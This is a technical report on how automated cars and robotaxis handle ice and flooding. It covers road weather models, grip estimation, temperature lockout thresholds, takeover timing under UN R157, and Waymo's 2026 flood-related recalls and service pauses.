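A road weather model calculates the surface temperature from the heat entering and leaving the road. In a simplified form, the balance for each square metre is:

C × dT/dt = (1 − a)S + L − εσT⁴ + H + G − E

C is the heat capacity of the surface layer, and dT/dt is how fast its temperature T changes. S is sunlight, and a is the share of it that the road reflects. L is heat radiation arriving from the sky and clouds, and εσT⁴ is what the road radiates back. H is heat from the air, G is heat from the ground, and E is heat lost through evaporation. When dew or frost forms, E becomes negative and warms the road slightly. Freezing water also releases heat, which keeps the surface near 0 °C until the water has frozen.

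On a clear night with the air at +2 °C, a wet road at 0 °C radiates about 300 watts per square metre and receives perhaps 230 from the sky. In a light wind, the air might add 20 watts and the ground 30, leaving a net loss of 20. A bridge gets no heat from the ground, so it loses 50. Ignoring evaporation, a film of water 0.1 millimetres deep would freeze in about 11 minutes on the bridge and 28 minutes on the road. Low cloud could return nearly all the radiation, and then neither would freeze.

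The model needs a second balance for water, in which rain, melting snow and condensation add water, while evaporation, drainage and traffic remove it. Better models also include salt and ploughing. Given a weather forecast, the model can predict road conditions hours ahead, so a robotaxi company can decide in the afternoon which streets to avoid at night.

An error in the model's cloud cover input can change the energy balance by tens of watts, and close to freezing, an error of one degree can make the model predict water instead of ice, or ice instead of water. The model may also lack information about a parked lorry that shades the road or a gutter that leaks onto it. Measurements from stations and passing cars can correct the temperature, but they may still miss a small patch of ice between them.

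### Conditions data from road authorities

TM4CAD, a project funded by the Conference of European Directors of Roads, proposed that road authorities and others supply automated cars with data on conditions that the cars cannot measure themselves. It called this "distributed ODD attribute value awareness". For example, a station might measure the fog ahead, and the car would compare the reading with its ODD.

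Kulmala, Kotilainen and colleagues (2023), in *Information exchange between traffic management centres and automated vehicles*, set out how good these data should be. For bad weather, the list includes visibility, precipitation, wind, surface state and grip. The targets are meant for around 2035, when the researchers expect enough connected cars to contribute data:

- a delay of less than 5 minutes after conditions change
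- a location accurate to 100 metres
- stations at critical spots, and otherwise about every 50 kilometres
- no more than 5% of events missed

Data that met these targets would be useful for planning, but it would not be enough protection against ice on its own. On the bridge in the example above, a 5-minute delay would use up almost half the time the water takes to freeze. Data accurate to 100 metres can't show which part of a street is icy, and if 5% of events go unreported, the absence of a warning does not mean that the road is safe. Kulmala and colleagues note that today's reports often identify only the stretch between two junctions, which can mean an accuracy of 0.5 to 10 kilometres.

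Who would run the service is also undecided. The researchers consider a neutral third party the most promising choice, possibly a public-private partnership. In a presentation for the website of the Finnish transport agency Traficom, Kulmala (2025) ranked this kind of ODD data fifth among the road directors' priorities for digital road information, behind priorities including asset management, speed limits and road works. A manufacturer setting a winter limit now should therefore not assume that every road authority will supply the data.

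### From uncertain evidence to a decision

An ODD monitor is software that compares current conditions with the ODD while the car drives. Subramanian and Büker give it three states: inside the ODD, at risk of leaving it, and outside. The car's controls were designed for good grip and may also be outside their ODD once the car is on ice, so the monitor has to act when there is a risk of ice, without waiting for proof.

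It first needs to know how much grip the current speed requires. Rearranging the stopping inequality gives:

μ_needed = v² / (2g(R − v·t))

At 50 km/h, with a sight distance of 60 metres and a response time of half a second, the car needs a μ of about 0.19 to stop within the sight distance. The monitor then has to estimate the probability that the road's μ is lower than that.

The 2025 study by Maanpää and colleagues does this by combining the probability of each surface class with the range of grip values recorded for that class:

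p(μ) = Σ P(class) × p(μ | class)

The cautious estimate is the value that μ should exceed with 95% probability. Suppose the camera model gives a 90% probability of water and 10% of ice, with μ spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5 on water and between 0.1 and 0.2 on ice. The average is about 0.42, but the cautious estimate is 0.15. With a 60-metre sight distance, using the cautious estimate instead of the average reduces the highest safe speed from about 73 to 45 km/h.

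If the probability of ice falls to 4%, however, the cautious estimate rises to about 0.40, because the rule leaves out the worst 5% of cases. A 4% chance of sliding through a pedestrian crossing is hardly acceptable. The 5% cutoff is therefore a safety decision, and the manufacturer should base it on how much harm a mistake would do.

The probabilities also have to be right. Maanpää and colleagues tested several methods on three drives that were not part of the training data. The infrared sensor's grip reading should have exceeded each method's cautious estimate 95% of the time. For one method, it exceeded the estimate only 67.5% of the time on a wet and slushy drive. The class-based method reached 88.8%, 99.6% and 97.7% on the three drives, but in the main test its cautious estimates were lower on average than the other methods', so it would make a car slow down more often on roads with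 enough grip.

Outside information can change what a camera image implies. Suppose the camera labels 95% of wet roads "wet", but also half of all clear ice. If a road weather model gives a 20% chance of ice on the bridge, the chance after a "wet" reading is:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 12%

If the model had given only a 1% chance, the result would be about 0.5%. The same image should make the car slow down in the first case but perhaps not in the second. This calculation assumes that the camera's errors are independent of the model's. Combining a camera and a lidar in the same way could give false confidence if slush covered both.

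The monitor also needs a rule for sensors that stop working. Subramanian and Büker describe an earlier proposal in which the range of permitted conditions narrows when part of the system fails. If dirt blocks the only camera that can recognise ice, the monitor could exclude every damp road near or below freezing but still allow roads that another sensor confirms are dry. It should also treat an outdated station report as missing information rather than as a sign that nothing has changed.

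A cautious monitor can raise many false alarms. Subramanian and Büker review one that checks whether a laser-based positioning system can work. All of its "inside the ODD" results were correct, but only 23.5% of its "outside" results were. A vehicle using a winter monitor with that record would rarely drive onto ice, but it would often stop unnecessarily.

If the minimum is 0.30 and the cautious estimate goes from 0.31 to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.28, a single threshold would switch the system off, on and off again within seconds. A Level 3 car could ask the human to take over, offer to resume driving, then ask the human to take over again. Engineers prevent this by using two thresholds, which is called hysteresis. The system might leave the ODD below 0.30 but return only after the estimate has stayed above 0.40 for ten minutes. The gap should be larger than the usual variation in the readings. The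 wait should cover more than one good stretch of road, because a car that has just left a frozen bridge may measure excellent grip on the asphalt beyond it while the next bridge is still frozen.

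## Whether a temperature lockout is enough

A temperature lockout makes the system unavailable whenever the outside thermometer reads below a set threshold. It avoids most of the difficulties of monitoring grip because it does not try to measure the road. Nearly every car already has the sensor, and the rule is simple to program. However, it can allow driving on a slippery road (missed ice) or forbid driving on a road with enough grip (false lockout).

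### What the rule assumes

To get from a thermometer reading to a decision about driving, a lockout relies on four assumptions:

- The temperature of the air at the car shows the temperature of the road.
- A road above the threshold has no ice on it.
- A road below the threshold is likely to be slippery.
- A slippery road has less grip than the car needs.

Frost is a common exception to the assumption about air and road temperature. On a clear, calm night with a humidity of around 80%, it can form on a road at −1 °C while the air is at +3 °C. Public forecasts may not help, because the US National Weather Service does not routinely measure pavement temperature or include it in them, as Gallus, Burkheimer and McCauley note in their work modelling frost on paved surfaces in Iowa.

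Drizzle can have the same effect. Xweather's *Weather at the core of driving safety* describes a driver in fog and drizzle, with the air just above freezing, who notices too late that the road is covered with ice. The scene is invented, and Xweather, which belongs to Vaisala, sells road weather data, but ice can form this way if the road is still below freezing when the drizzle lands. In a traffic jam, heat from the engine and from other cars can also make the thermometer read too high.

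Setting the air-temperature threshold above 0 °C allows for roads that are colder than the air. If the road can be up to 5 °C colder, the threshold has to be at least +5 °C. On a sunny afternoon, however, that threshold can lock the car out of a road that is well above freezing.

Even a perfect reading of the road's temperature would not rule out ice. Suppose 2 centimetres of packed snow, half as dense as water, lie on a street during a thaw. Each square metre holds 10 kilograms of snow, which takes about 3.3 million joules to melt. If the snow absorbs heat at 100 watts per square metre, it lasts more than nine hours. Its surface stays at 0 °C throughout, so a rule that forbids driving below 0 °C would allow the car to drive on the melting snow.

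The reading also applies only to the spot where the car took it. Xweather gives the example of the motorway between Houston and Dallas, an important test route for autonomous trucks. The route has a few dozen overpasses in 240 miles. A truck could measure +1 °C for many miles and then reach an overpass at −1 °C.

A cold road is often not slippery. According to *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023), winter friction depends mainly on snow, ice and water, and a dry road at −10 °C has none of these. Salt can also keep a cold road free of ice. Almkvist, David and colleagues (2023) report in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Cold Climates* that their vehicles often measured wet or moist roads at surface temperatures below 0 °C because winter maintenance had prevented ice.

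*Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* uses temperature in a better way than a fixed threshold does. It scores road conditions from 0 (no hindrance) to 1, and scores the surface temperature by its distance from the freezing point, with 1 at or below that point and 0 at five degrees or more above it. If the freezing point is that of the brine on the road, a road at −2 °C with brine that freezes at −6 °C is four degrees above its freezing point. The same road would count as frozen under a fixed threshold of 0 °C.

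Finally, a slippery road may still have enough grip for a slow vehicle. By the stopping inequality, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h on a flat, straight road, with a clear view of 60 metres and a response time of half a second, needs a μ of only about 0.06. Packed snow has three times as much, at 0.2. A car travelling at 130 km/h with a clear view of 150 metres needs about 0.50, which a wet road at +15 °C may not provide. Because a lockout at 0 °C doesn't account for speed, it would stop the shuttle in the cold and let the car drive too fast in warm rain.

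### How well air temperature predicts road temperature

Almkvist and colleagues tested the link between air and road temperature directly, using data from fixed road weather stations and from vehicles that measured air temperature and road conditions. They then compared estimates of road surface temperature from the car's air thermometer with estimates from a road weather model.

To compare the two, the researchers used a ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). It shows how a warning performs at every possible threshold. For each threshold, the curve plots two shares against each other:

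true positive rate = dangerous occasions with a warning / all dangerous occasions

false positive rate = safe occasions with a warning / all safe occasions

Raising the temperature threshold increases both the share of dangerous occasions that trigger a lockout and the share of safe ones that do. Plotting the first share against the second for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it, or AUC, measures how well the method separates dangerous from safe occasions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen dangerous occasion as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one. For a thermometer, this is the probability that the dangerous occasion has the lower reading.

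The AUC was 0.917 for the air thermometer and 0.985 for the road weather model, so the thermometer ranks about one pair in 12 in the wrong order and the model about one in 67. The study treats air temperature as an indicator of road temperature, so a "dangerous" occasion appears to mean one when the road was below freezing, whether or not it was slippery.

An AUC of 0.917 is high, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a lockout has to work at one. The true positive rate was 67% with the thermometer and 94% with the model, so out of 100 dangerous occasions, the thermometer would miss 33 and the model 6. A higher temperature threshold would catch more of the 33, but it would also add false warnings, and Almkvist and colleagues found that the thermometer alone could already produce many.

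Adding a camera could improve on a thermometer alone, because the car would give a warning only if the air is cold and the road does not look dry. Almkvist and colleagues calculated that a thermometer and a dashboard camera together should detect 93% of slippery occasions, but with a rate of false warnings as high as 73%. They note that a dashboard camera may not be accurate enough to tell a wet road from an icy one. Such a system would give a false warning on a road at −2 °C that is wet but kept from freezing by salt.

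The study's abstract does not define "rate of false warnings", which has two common meanings. If it means the share of warnings that are false, a car that meets 100 slippery occasions gives 93 correct warnings and about 250 false ones. It could also mean the false positive rate, which is the share of safe occasions on which the car gives a warning. In that case, if 5% of occasions are slippery, the car would give nearly 1,400 false warnings along with the 93 correct ones.

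The 73% seems more likely to be the share of warnings that were false, because a system that warned on nearly three quarters of safe occasions would be almost useless. But such a high false positive rate is possible if the data came mainly from cold, damp roads. At that rate, most warnings would be false unless at least 44% of occasions were slippery. Either way, a manufacturer that turned every warning into a lockout would mostly stop cars on safe roads.

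### What a higher threshold costs

The number of hours that a lockout costs depends on the climate. Take a hypothetical city with a climate roughly like Munich's, where the average temperatures from January to December are 0, 1, 5, 9, 14, 17, 19, 19, 14, 10, 4 and 1 °C. Assume that the hourly temperatures in each month follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The share of the year below a threshold θ is then:

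share = (1/12) × Σ Φ((θ − mᵢ) / 5)

Here mᵢ is the average for month *i*, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

To count the errors as well, assume that the roads are icy for 200 hours a year and that the air temperature during those hours averages −1 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C. These figures allow for ice that forms in milder air.

| Threshold | Hours locked out per year | Share of the year | Share of January | Icy hours missed, out of 200 | Hours of false lockout |
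|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1,300 | 15% | 50% | 74 | 1,170 |
| 4 °C | 2,550 | 29% | 79% | 10 | 2,360 |
| 7 °C | 3,570 | 41% | 92% | 1 | 3,370 |

At 0 °C the lockout misses more than a third of the icy hours, and 90% of the hours it forbids are safe. Raising the threshold to 4 °C catches 64 more icy hours but forbids nearly 20 more safe hours for each one. Raising it further to 7 °C catches only nine more icy hours and forbids more than 110 additional safe hours for each.

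Where to stop depends on how much worse it is to drive on ice for an hour than to lose an hour of safe driving. If p is the probability of ice at a given thermometer reading, and driving on ice is k times as bad, a lockout at that reading is worthwhile when:

p × k > 1 − p

In the hypothetical city, p is about 9% at 0 °C, 2% at 4 °C and 0.2% at 7 °C. The right threshold is therefore 0 °C if k is about 10, 4 °C if k is about 50, and 7 °C only if k is about 450. The value of k depends on speed and traffic, and the manufacturer should have to justify it. A regulator may prefer to cap the number of icy hours missed, however much availability is lost.

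For a real service, the manufacturer should replace the assumed temperatures with hourly records from the city it serves and weight the hours by demand. Cold hours are most frequent at night and in the early morning, so a commuter service might lose a much larger share of its trips to a lockout than its share of hours, and a service for afternoon shoppers a much smaller one.

Xweather's *Road weather for assisted and autonomous driving* estimates that cars relying only on their own temperature sensors have their automated functions deactivated 20.4% of the time over a year, compared with 10% for cars that use road weather data. The difference is about 900 hours. The 20.4% is plausible, since it lies between the results for 0 and 4 °C in the table. But Xweather sells road weather data, and it doesn't name the places or the threshold behind the figures. The comparison also leaves out how often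 each system fails to detect ice, and halving the deactivated time is an improvement only if the added hours of automated driving are not on slippery roads.

### The case for a lockout

A temperature lockout is much easier to check than a camera model trained on a million images. A test team can put the car in a climate chamber, cool it below the threshold and see whether the system switches off. After a crash, an investigator can compare the recorded temperature with the threshold and tell within minutes whether the rule worked.

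The thermometer also fails for different reasons than the other sensors do. Clear ice can look like water on camera, but it doesn't affect an air thermometer. Slush that covers a camera and a lidar may leave the thermometer working. If the threshold is high enough, the rule misses very little ice, even though it doesn't measure the road itself.

False lockouts matter least when the car already has a driver. A Level 3 system that works only in motorway traffic jams is a convenience, and the driver can take the wheel when it is unavailable. If the car reaches the threshold during a trip, the air temperature usually changes slowly enough for an orderly handover. A lockout at 7 °C is a defensible choice for a first version of such a system with little winter testing.

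A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so in the hypothetical city a threshold of 7 °C would close the service for 92% of January. It would also stop the whole fleet at once, even if only a few streets were icy, because air temperature is much the same across a city. Passengers would needlessly lose their taxis on cold, dry evenings, and some might drive themselves or walk along icy pavements instead.

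Another risk is that the company will lower the threshold over time. Customers notice false lockouts and complain about them, and the company's own records would show that roads were safe in more than 90% of the locked-out hours. Missed ice is rare and usually causes no accident, so everyday experience would make even a correct threshold look too high.

Having a driver in the car also protects less against missed ice than against false lockouts. If the thermometer reads +5 °C on the approach to a frozen bridge, the lockout does not trigger a takeover request, so the driver may be watching a film when the car starts to slide.

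### Slippery roads in warm weather

No temperature threshold protects against low grip from causes other than cold. In deep standing water, tyres can lose contact with the road at any temperature. Wet leaves can cover a road at 8 °C in October, and oil can do so in August.

Hail can put ice on a road in summer. A layer 1 centimetre deep might contain 6 kilograms of ice per square metre, which needs about 2 million joules to melt. If the warm road and air together supply 1,000 watts per square metre, the layer lasts about half an hour, even though the air may be at +15 °C. Xweather lists hail among the events that can lead an operator to suspend an autonomous fleet immediately.

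The ODD needs separate limits for conditions that make roads slippery above the lockout temperature. The California DMV permit for Drive Pilot sets two such limits, for heavy rain and flooded roads. A manufacturer that has only a lockout may raise its temperature threshold after a crash on a slippery road. But if the cause was hail in June or leaves in October, the higher threshold would not prevent a similar crash and would reduce the hours when the system can be used.

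### The thresholds manufacturers use

Many cars have long had a milder version of the rule, a snowflake symbol that lights up when the temperature falls below a certain point. In *Auto industry must do more to address impact of weather* (2023), Atkinson quotes Petri Marjava, the head of automotive at Vaisala Xweather, who calls the symbol a general alarm. Temperature is weak evidence of ice, but using it to warn drivers is sensible because they can then look at the road. With a lockout, temperature alone determines whether the vehicle can operate.

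Some manufacturers apparently use a temperature lockout for driver assistance. *Nordic data companies unveil a new integrated data set*, a press release from Vaisala Xweather and the Swedish company NIRA Dynamics, states that many electric cars switch off assisted driving based on crude estimates, such as a temperature below 4 °C or a change in the tyres' rolling resistance. The release names no models, and both companies sell an alternative. The claim also concerns driver-supervised assistance, so it does not show that any Level 3 or Level 4 system uses a 4 °C cutoff.

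Drive Pilot has some kind of temperature limit. Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), the American owner's manual for the system, states that the weather may not permit its use, "e.g. in darkness, low outside temperatures, or precipitation". The company's British English online manual has nearly the same wording. Neither gives a number, so an owner can't tell whether "low" means +4 °C or −10 °C.

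The manual does not give a reason for the limit either. The limit may be there because of ice, but a manufacturer could also set one because of the tyres or hardware, or because it has not tested the system in the cold. An outsider therefore cannot judge whether the threshold is high enough for its purpose.

Drive Pilot uses other evidence about the road besides temperature. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), the car has a road moisture sensor. The manual says the system may be unavailable when the electronic stability control (ESP) issues a warning or intervenes. Such a warning or intervention is strong evidence of a slippery road, but it comes only once the tyres have begun to slide.

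Drive Pilot has a thermometer and a moisture sensor, so it could in principle allow driving on a cold, dry motorway and exclude a cold, wet one. The documents do not show whether it combines the two readings this way or treats each as a separate limit.

Even the instructions for technicians omit the temperature limit. Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT cannot be activated system currently unavailable* (2024), a bulletin issued that September, covers cars in which the system would not switch on. It tells technicians to look for fault codes, check the calibration of the radars and then verify the conditions in the owner's manual. A customer who complains in January may simply have reached the temperature limit, but a technician who follows the bulletin has no figure to check the temperature against.

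BMW has published even less about the cold. Its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, went on sale in Germany for cars built from March 2024. BMW's launch announcement limits the system to motorways with separated carriageways and to speeds of up to 60 km/h, and emphasises that it also works in the dark. *Road to autonomous driving*, a later BMW announcement about the system's approval alongside a Level 2 system, adds that the driver must be ready to take over within a few seconds. Neither announcement mentions a temperature limit or any other limit for winter weather.

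The California permit does not specify a temperature either. Its general exclusion of weather that affects performance could cover cold, but it leaves the threshold to the company. Neither Level 3 system therefore has a published figure that another manufacturer could copy or a regulator could use for comparison. Anyone assessing either system should ask for the temperature threshold, the reason for it, the position of the sensor, and the number of icy hours the threshold would have missed in past winters.

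### Using the thermometer as one input

A thermometer can reliably show when ice is unlikely. In the hypothetical city, only one of the 200 icy hours occurs at 7 °C or above, so the car can usually do without a detailed check for ice in that range, provided that it has other ways of detecting hail and standing water. Below 7 °C, the cold should trigger a closer look at the road instead of a lockout. In the style of ASAM's draft notation, the rule might be:

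```
keep(air_temperature < 7 => ice_check == passed)
```

The ice check can use any evidence the manufacturer can defend, such as data from an infrared sensor, a road weather model and roadside stations. If the check is unavailable because a sensor is dirty or the connection has failed, it counts as not passed, and the rule reverts to a simple lockout at 7 °C. This makes the car available less often without making it less safe.

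Suppose the check detects 95% of icy hours and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. It would miss about 10 of the 199 icy hours below 7 °C. Adding the one icy hour at higher temperatures brings the total to about 11, almost the same as for a plain lockout at 4 °C. But the car would lose only about 170 safe hours a year instead of 2,360.

Air temperature is also useful within the ice check, as an input to the road weather model, and it can reveal a faulty sensor. If a camera reports ice after a week at +20 °C, either hail has fallen or the camera is wrong, and both are reasons to slow the car down.

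The error rates in this example are assumptions. A single average for the whole winter would make most systems look better than they are near freezing, because checking for ice is much harder on a damp road at −1 °C than on a dry one at −10 °C. The manufacturer therefore needs to measure the error rates separately for damp roads within a few degrees of freezing, including salted ones, before it replaces the lockout.

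## What the vehicle and its operator do at the limit

When the ice check fails, the car or the company must respond, and its options depend mainly on how much warning it has. With a day's notice, a robotaxi company can keep its cars in the depot. A car that detects ice under its wheels can do little more than slow down without sliding.

| Action | What it requires knowing | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|
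| Cancel the service | How likely ice is in the city, and when | Hours |
| Refuse to start a trip | Conditions along the whole route until the trip ends | Before the passenger gets in |
| Reroute | Which roads are icy, and a detour that isn't | Before the last junction |
| Slow down and continue | A cautious estimate of the grip ahead | About 50 m to slow from 50 to 20 km/h |
| Ask a driver to take over | That the limit is near, and that the driver can respond | At least 10 seconds |
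| Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre | Where the car can stop, and the grip available on the way | None, though more warning gives better stopping places |

When the company stops offering new rides, cars already on the road still have to finish their trips and drive home. If that takes an hour, the company has to stop offering rides an hour before ice forms. The film of water on the bridge in the earlier example froze in 11 minutes, so waiting for the first report of ice would be too late.

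Forecasts also cover areas much larger than a street. Waymo (2022), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, notes that weather stations are typically at airports, and that conditions can differ even between San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district. An operator that bases its limit on such a forecast has to suspend service across the whole city or accept that some streets will be worse than predicted.

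Refusing a trip is easier on passengers than abandoning it halfway, but before setting off the car has to check the conditions expected on arrival as well as those at departure. A 40-minute trip that starts on wet roads at dusk may end on frozen ones. Rerouting works for a single icy bridge but not for freezing rain, and a detour along side streets may be worse than the main road if salting lorries have not reached them.

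A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but a person in a control room may be able to help. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. A remote assistant gives the car guidance, such as a path around an obstacle, while the software continues to drive. A remote driver steers and brakes over a wireless link. The assistant can't take over a moving car, so the car normally has to stop first, which is difficult on ice. The remote driver can take over while the car is moving, but has to work from delayed video and can't feel the tyres slip. The paper generally favours remote driving, and Hans works for Vay, a company that provides it. Both kinds of help are most useful before the car reaches the ice.

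### Ten seconds to take over

United Nations Regulation R157 covers automated lane keeping. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after the request began before starting its minimal risk manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. At 95 km/h, Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany, a car covers about 264 metres in that time.

The car then still has to stop, and the regulation requires the system to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that limit needs a μ of about 0.41, which a wet road may provide but snow and ice do not. The table gives the total distance from the takeover request to standstill if the driver never responds and the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds.

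| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Total, braking at 4 m/s² | Total on packed snow (μ = 0.2) | Total on ice (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 201 m | 237 m | 308 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 351 m | 441 m | 619 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 524 m | 693 m | 1,026 m |

A camera system that estimates grip up to 50 metres ahead gives at most 1.9 seconds' notice at 95 km/h. That is too short for an orderly takeover before the car reaches the ice, so the warning has to come from a roadside station, a road weather model or another car.

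The regulation is less strict about weather than about places. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted motorway, the system must issue a takeover request early enough for the car to be able to stop before reaching it. Bad weather counts as an unplanned event, so the system must issue the request only once it has detected the problem. A manufacturer can exceed this requirement by treating a bridge with an ice warning as a planned event. At 95 km/h on a wet road, the request would then have to come at least 351 metres before the bridge.

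The car can slow down while it waits for the driver to take over. If it slows at 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle enough for most winter surfaces, it will be doing 59 km/h after 10 seconds and will have covered 214 metres, instead of 264 at constant speed. The driver then takes over at a much lower speed, which helps if they react to the ice by braking or steering too sharply, a likely mistake for someone who was not watching the road.

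### When stopping is the wrong response

A minimal risk manoeuvre usually ends with the car stationary, which is sensible when a sensor fails on a dry road. On ice, the car may not be able to stop at the planned spot, and it may not be safe after it stops.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h reaches a 30-metre frozen bridge and detects the ice only when its wheels begin to slip. Stopping at μ = 0.1 would take 98 metres, so full braking on the bridge would slow the car only to about 42 km/h and leave no grip for steering. If the road beyond is dry, the car can stop there from that speed in about 9 metres. Unless something is in the way, it should therefore keep straight, brake very lightly on the ice and do most of its braking after the bridge.

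If the whole road ahead is icy, the car instead has to slow down early and gently, and look for a flat place away from traffic. A motorway shoulder may be a poor choice, because ploughs and salting lorries often treat it last. With a μ of 0.1, a parked car slides on a gradient steeper than about 10%, so a car that stops there has not reached SAE's "stable, stopped condition".

A robotaxi that stops on an icy road can be hit by other cars, because their drivers face the same ice. A driver who comes round a bend at 50 km/h, sees a stationary robotaxi 60 metres ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to react would stop in about 33 metres on dry asphalt. On ice at μ = 0.1, the same driver would hit the robotaxi at about 39 km/h. The passengers may be no safer outside, on a slippery road among sliding cars.

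The plan for an ODD exit must therefore list acceptable stopping places and allow the vehicle to drive slowly to one of them, which SAE permits. The manufacturer then has to test slow driving on ice even if its ODD excludes ice.

### Narrowing the ODD while driving

Between normal driving and stopping lies the option of continuing under tighter limits. In 2018, Krzysztof Czarnecki's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada proposed a way to do this after a fault. The car carries a version of its ODD in software and restricts it to match what the car can still do. The group called the result a restricted operational domain. In simplified notation:

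ROD(t) = {x ∈ ODD : the car can handle x with what still works at time t}

Here x is a combination of conditions, such as a city street at night in rain. A car that loses a long-range sensor might stop using motorways but continue driving on slow streets, instead of stopping at once. The restricted domain always lies inside the original ODD, so the car never enters conditions it wasn't designed for.

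The Waterloo proposal starts from faults in the car, while Fraunhofer's later work on motorway driving, described earlier, deals with changes in the weather and limits how long the car may take to become safe again. The car may need only a few seconds. At 80 km/h and with a response time of half a second, a car can safely follow another at 16 metres on dry asphalt if the front car can brake at μ = 0.8 and the one behind at 0.7. If both then drive onto packed snow, where the front car has a μ of 0.3 and the one behind can count on only 0.2, the gap has to be 53 metres.

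If the car behind slows to 70 km/h, it needs a gap of only 22 metres. Slowing at 1 metre per second squared, it reaches a safe gap in about 4 seconds. Until then, it would hit the front car if that car braked hard.

The same problem arises whenever the limits tighten. If an ice warning lowers the maximum speed from 95 to 60 km/h, a car doing 95 is already outside its restricted domain. Every restriction therefore needs a rule for moving into the smaller domain, with its own distance and deceleration. The micro-ODDs that Koopman and colleagues proposed could define these smaller domains in advance, so that engineers can test each domain and each transition between domains.

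If an ODD excludes ice, narrowing it can't allow slow driving on ice. The robotaxi clause forbids icy roads at any speed, so a taxi may not drive on ice even at 20 km/h, except to reach a stopping place. A company that wants its taxis to continue slowly on ice has to include that in the ODD from the start and prove that it is safe.

### Waymo and the floods of 2026

Waymo dealt with several ODD exits in 2026, caused by water rather than ice. On 20 April, one of its cars, with nobody on board, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that the car drove into the water. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed".

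The filing describes the defect similarly, saying that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such a lane. So the sensors had found the hazard, but the car responded wrongly. Slowing down and continuing can be right for packed snow, but it is wrong for water of unknown depth, where a slower car can still float or stall.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation" of its system, in practice narrowing the ODD. This interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA asked the company to describe it in an amended filing.

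A month after the restrictions took effect, an empty Waymo car got into trouble on a flooded street in Atlanta. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car standing in water almost up to its headlights. The April restrictions applied to faster roads, so the car may have been complying with them, but they had not solved the wider problem of flooded roads. Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta. It also paused service in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast severe weather, according to Quartz (2026).

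*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that at about 10:20 a.m. on 18 November, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in front of a manhole spouting water and blocked one of the few lanes that traffic could still use. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and the passenger could no longer reach customer support.

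Waymo told its app users shortly after 11 a.m. that it had paused the service. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) adds that the company had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its operations before the full pause. The reduction presumably limited how many cars got stuck. But the pause came about 40 minutes after the car blocked Oak Street, too late to keep passengers out of the floods.

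Five days later Waymo acted on the forecast alone. On Sunday 22 November it announced that it would stop serving the Bay Area at 4 a.m. the next day, citing "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories" (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). An atmospheric river is a long band of moist air that can bring very heavy rain, and king tides are the highest of the year. The pause had no end date (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

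A pause of this kind keeps robotaxis out of the water however their software would have handled it, so it is not evidence that the software has improved. The November events do show that Waymo was unwilling to rely on onboard detection alone in a severe storm, even though its cars could recognise water and stop for it.

### How ice differs from floodwater

A car that detects a flood ahead is usually still on a road with some grip. At 40 mph on wet asphalt with a μ of 0.4, it can stop in about 50 metres, including a response time of half a second. On ice with a μ of 0.1, it needs 172 metres. A software change that makes the car stop as well as slow down could largely solve the flooding problem, but it would help with ice only if the car detected the ice from much further away.

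Water is easier to find than clear ice. It collects in low places that a company can mark on a map, and water spouting from a manhole is easy to see.

Forecasts are less helpful for ice. Public agencies issued days of warnings about the November storms. But frost can form without a storm, so a rule that pauses service only for official storm warnings would not cover it. With a road weather model, a company could keep its vehicles off a few bridges between midnight and 8 a.m. and keep the rest of its service running.

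### What caution costs

Stopping protects a car from the hazard ahead but can delay everyone behind it. The blocked lane on Oak Street held up people who had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi. On an icy road, a stationary car can also delay the ploughs and salting lorries that would make the road safe again.

The problem grows with the size of the fleet, since cars with the same software tend to stop for the same reason at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that one resident saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of failed traffic lights. That may well be true, but a driverless car waiting at a junction still takes up space when the city has least to spare. Freezing rain could stop a fleet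 in the same way, and other cars could then slide into the stopped vehicles.

Cancelling the service early avoids this but also prevents rides that would have gone well. Focal News' *Waymo Halts San Francisco Robotaxi Service as Powerful Storms, King Tides Approach* (2026) points out that the pause removed a way to reach airports and family gatherings in a holiday week. Waymo stopped at 4 a.m. on Monday, the day the mayor had advised residents to use for errands and holiday travel before conditions got worse.

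Driving into floodwater is also dangerous, and a robotaxi passenger can't reverse the car out. On the morning of 18 November, San Francisco's fire department rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater, and Barmann reports that the water was about three feet deep in part of the Mission District.

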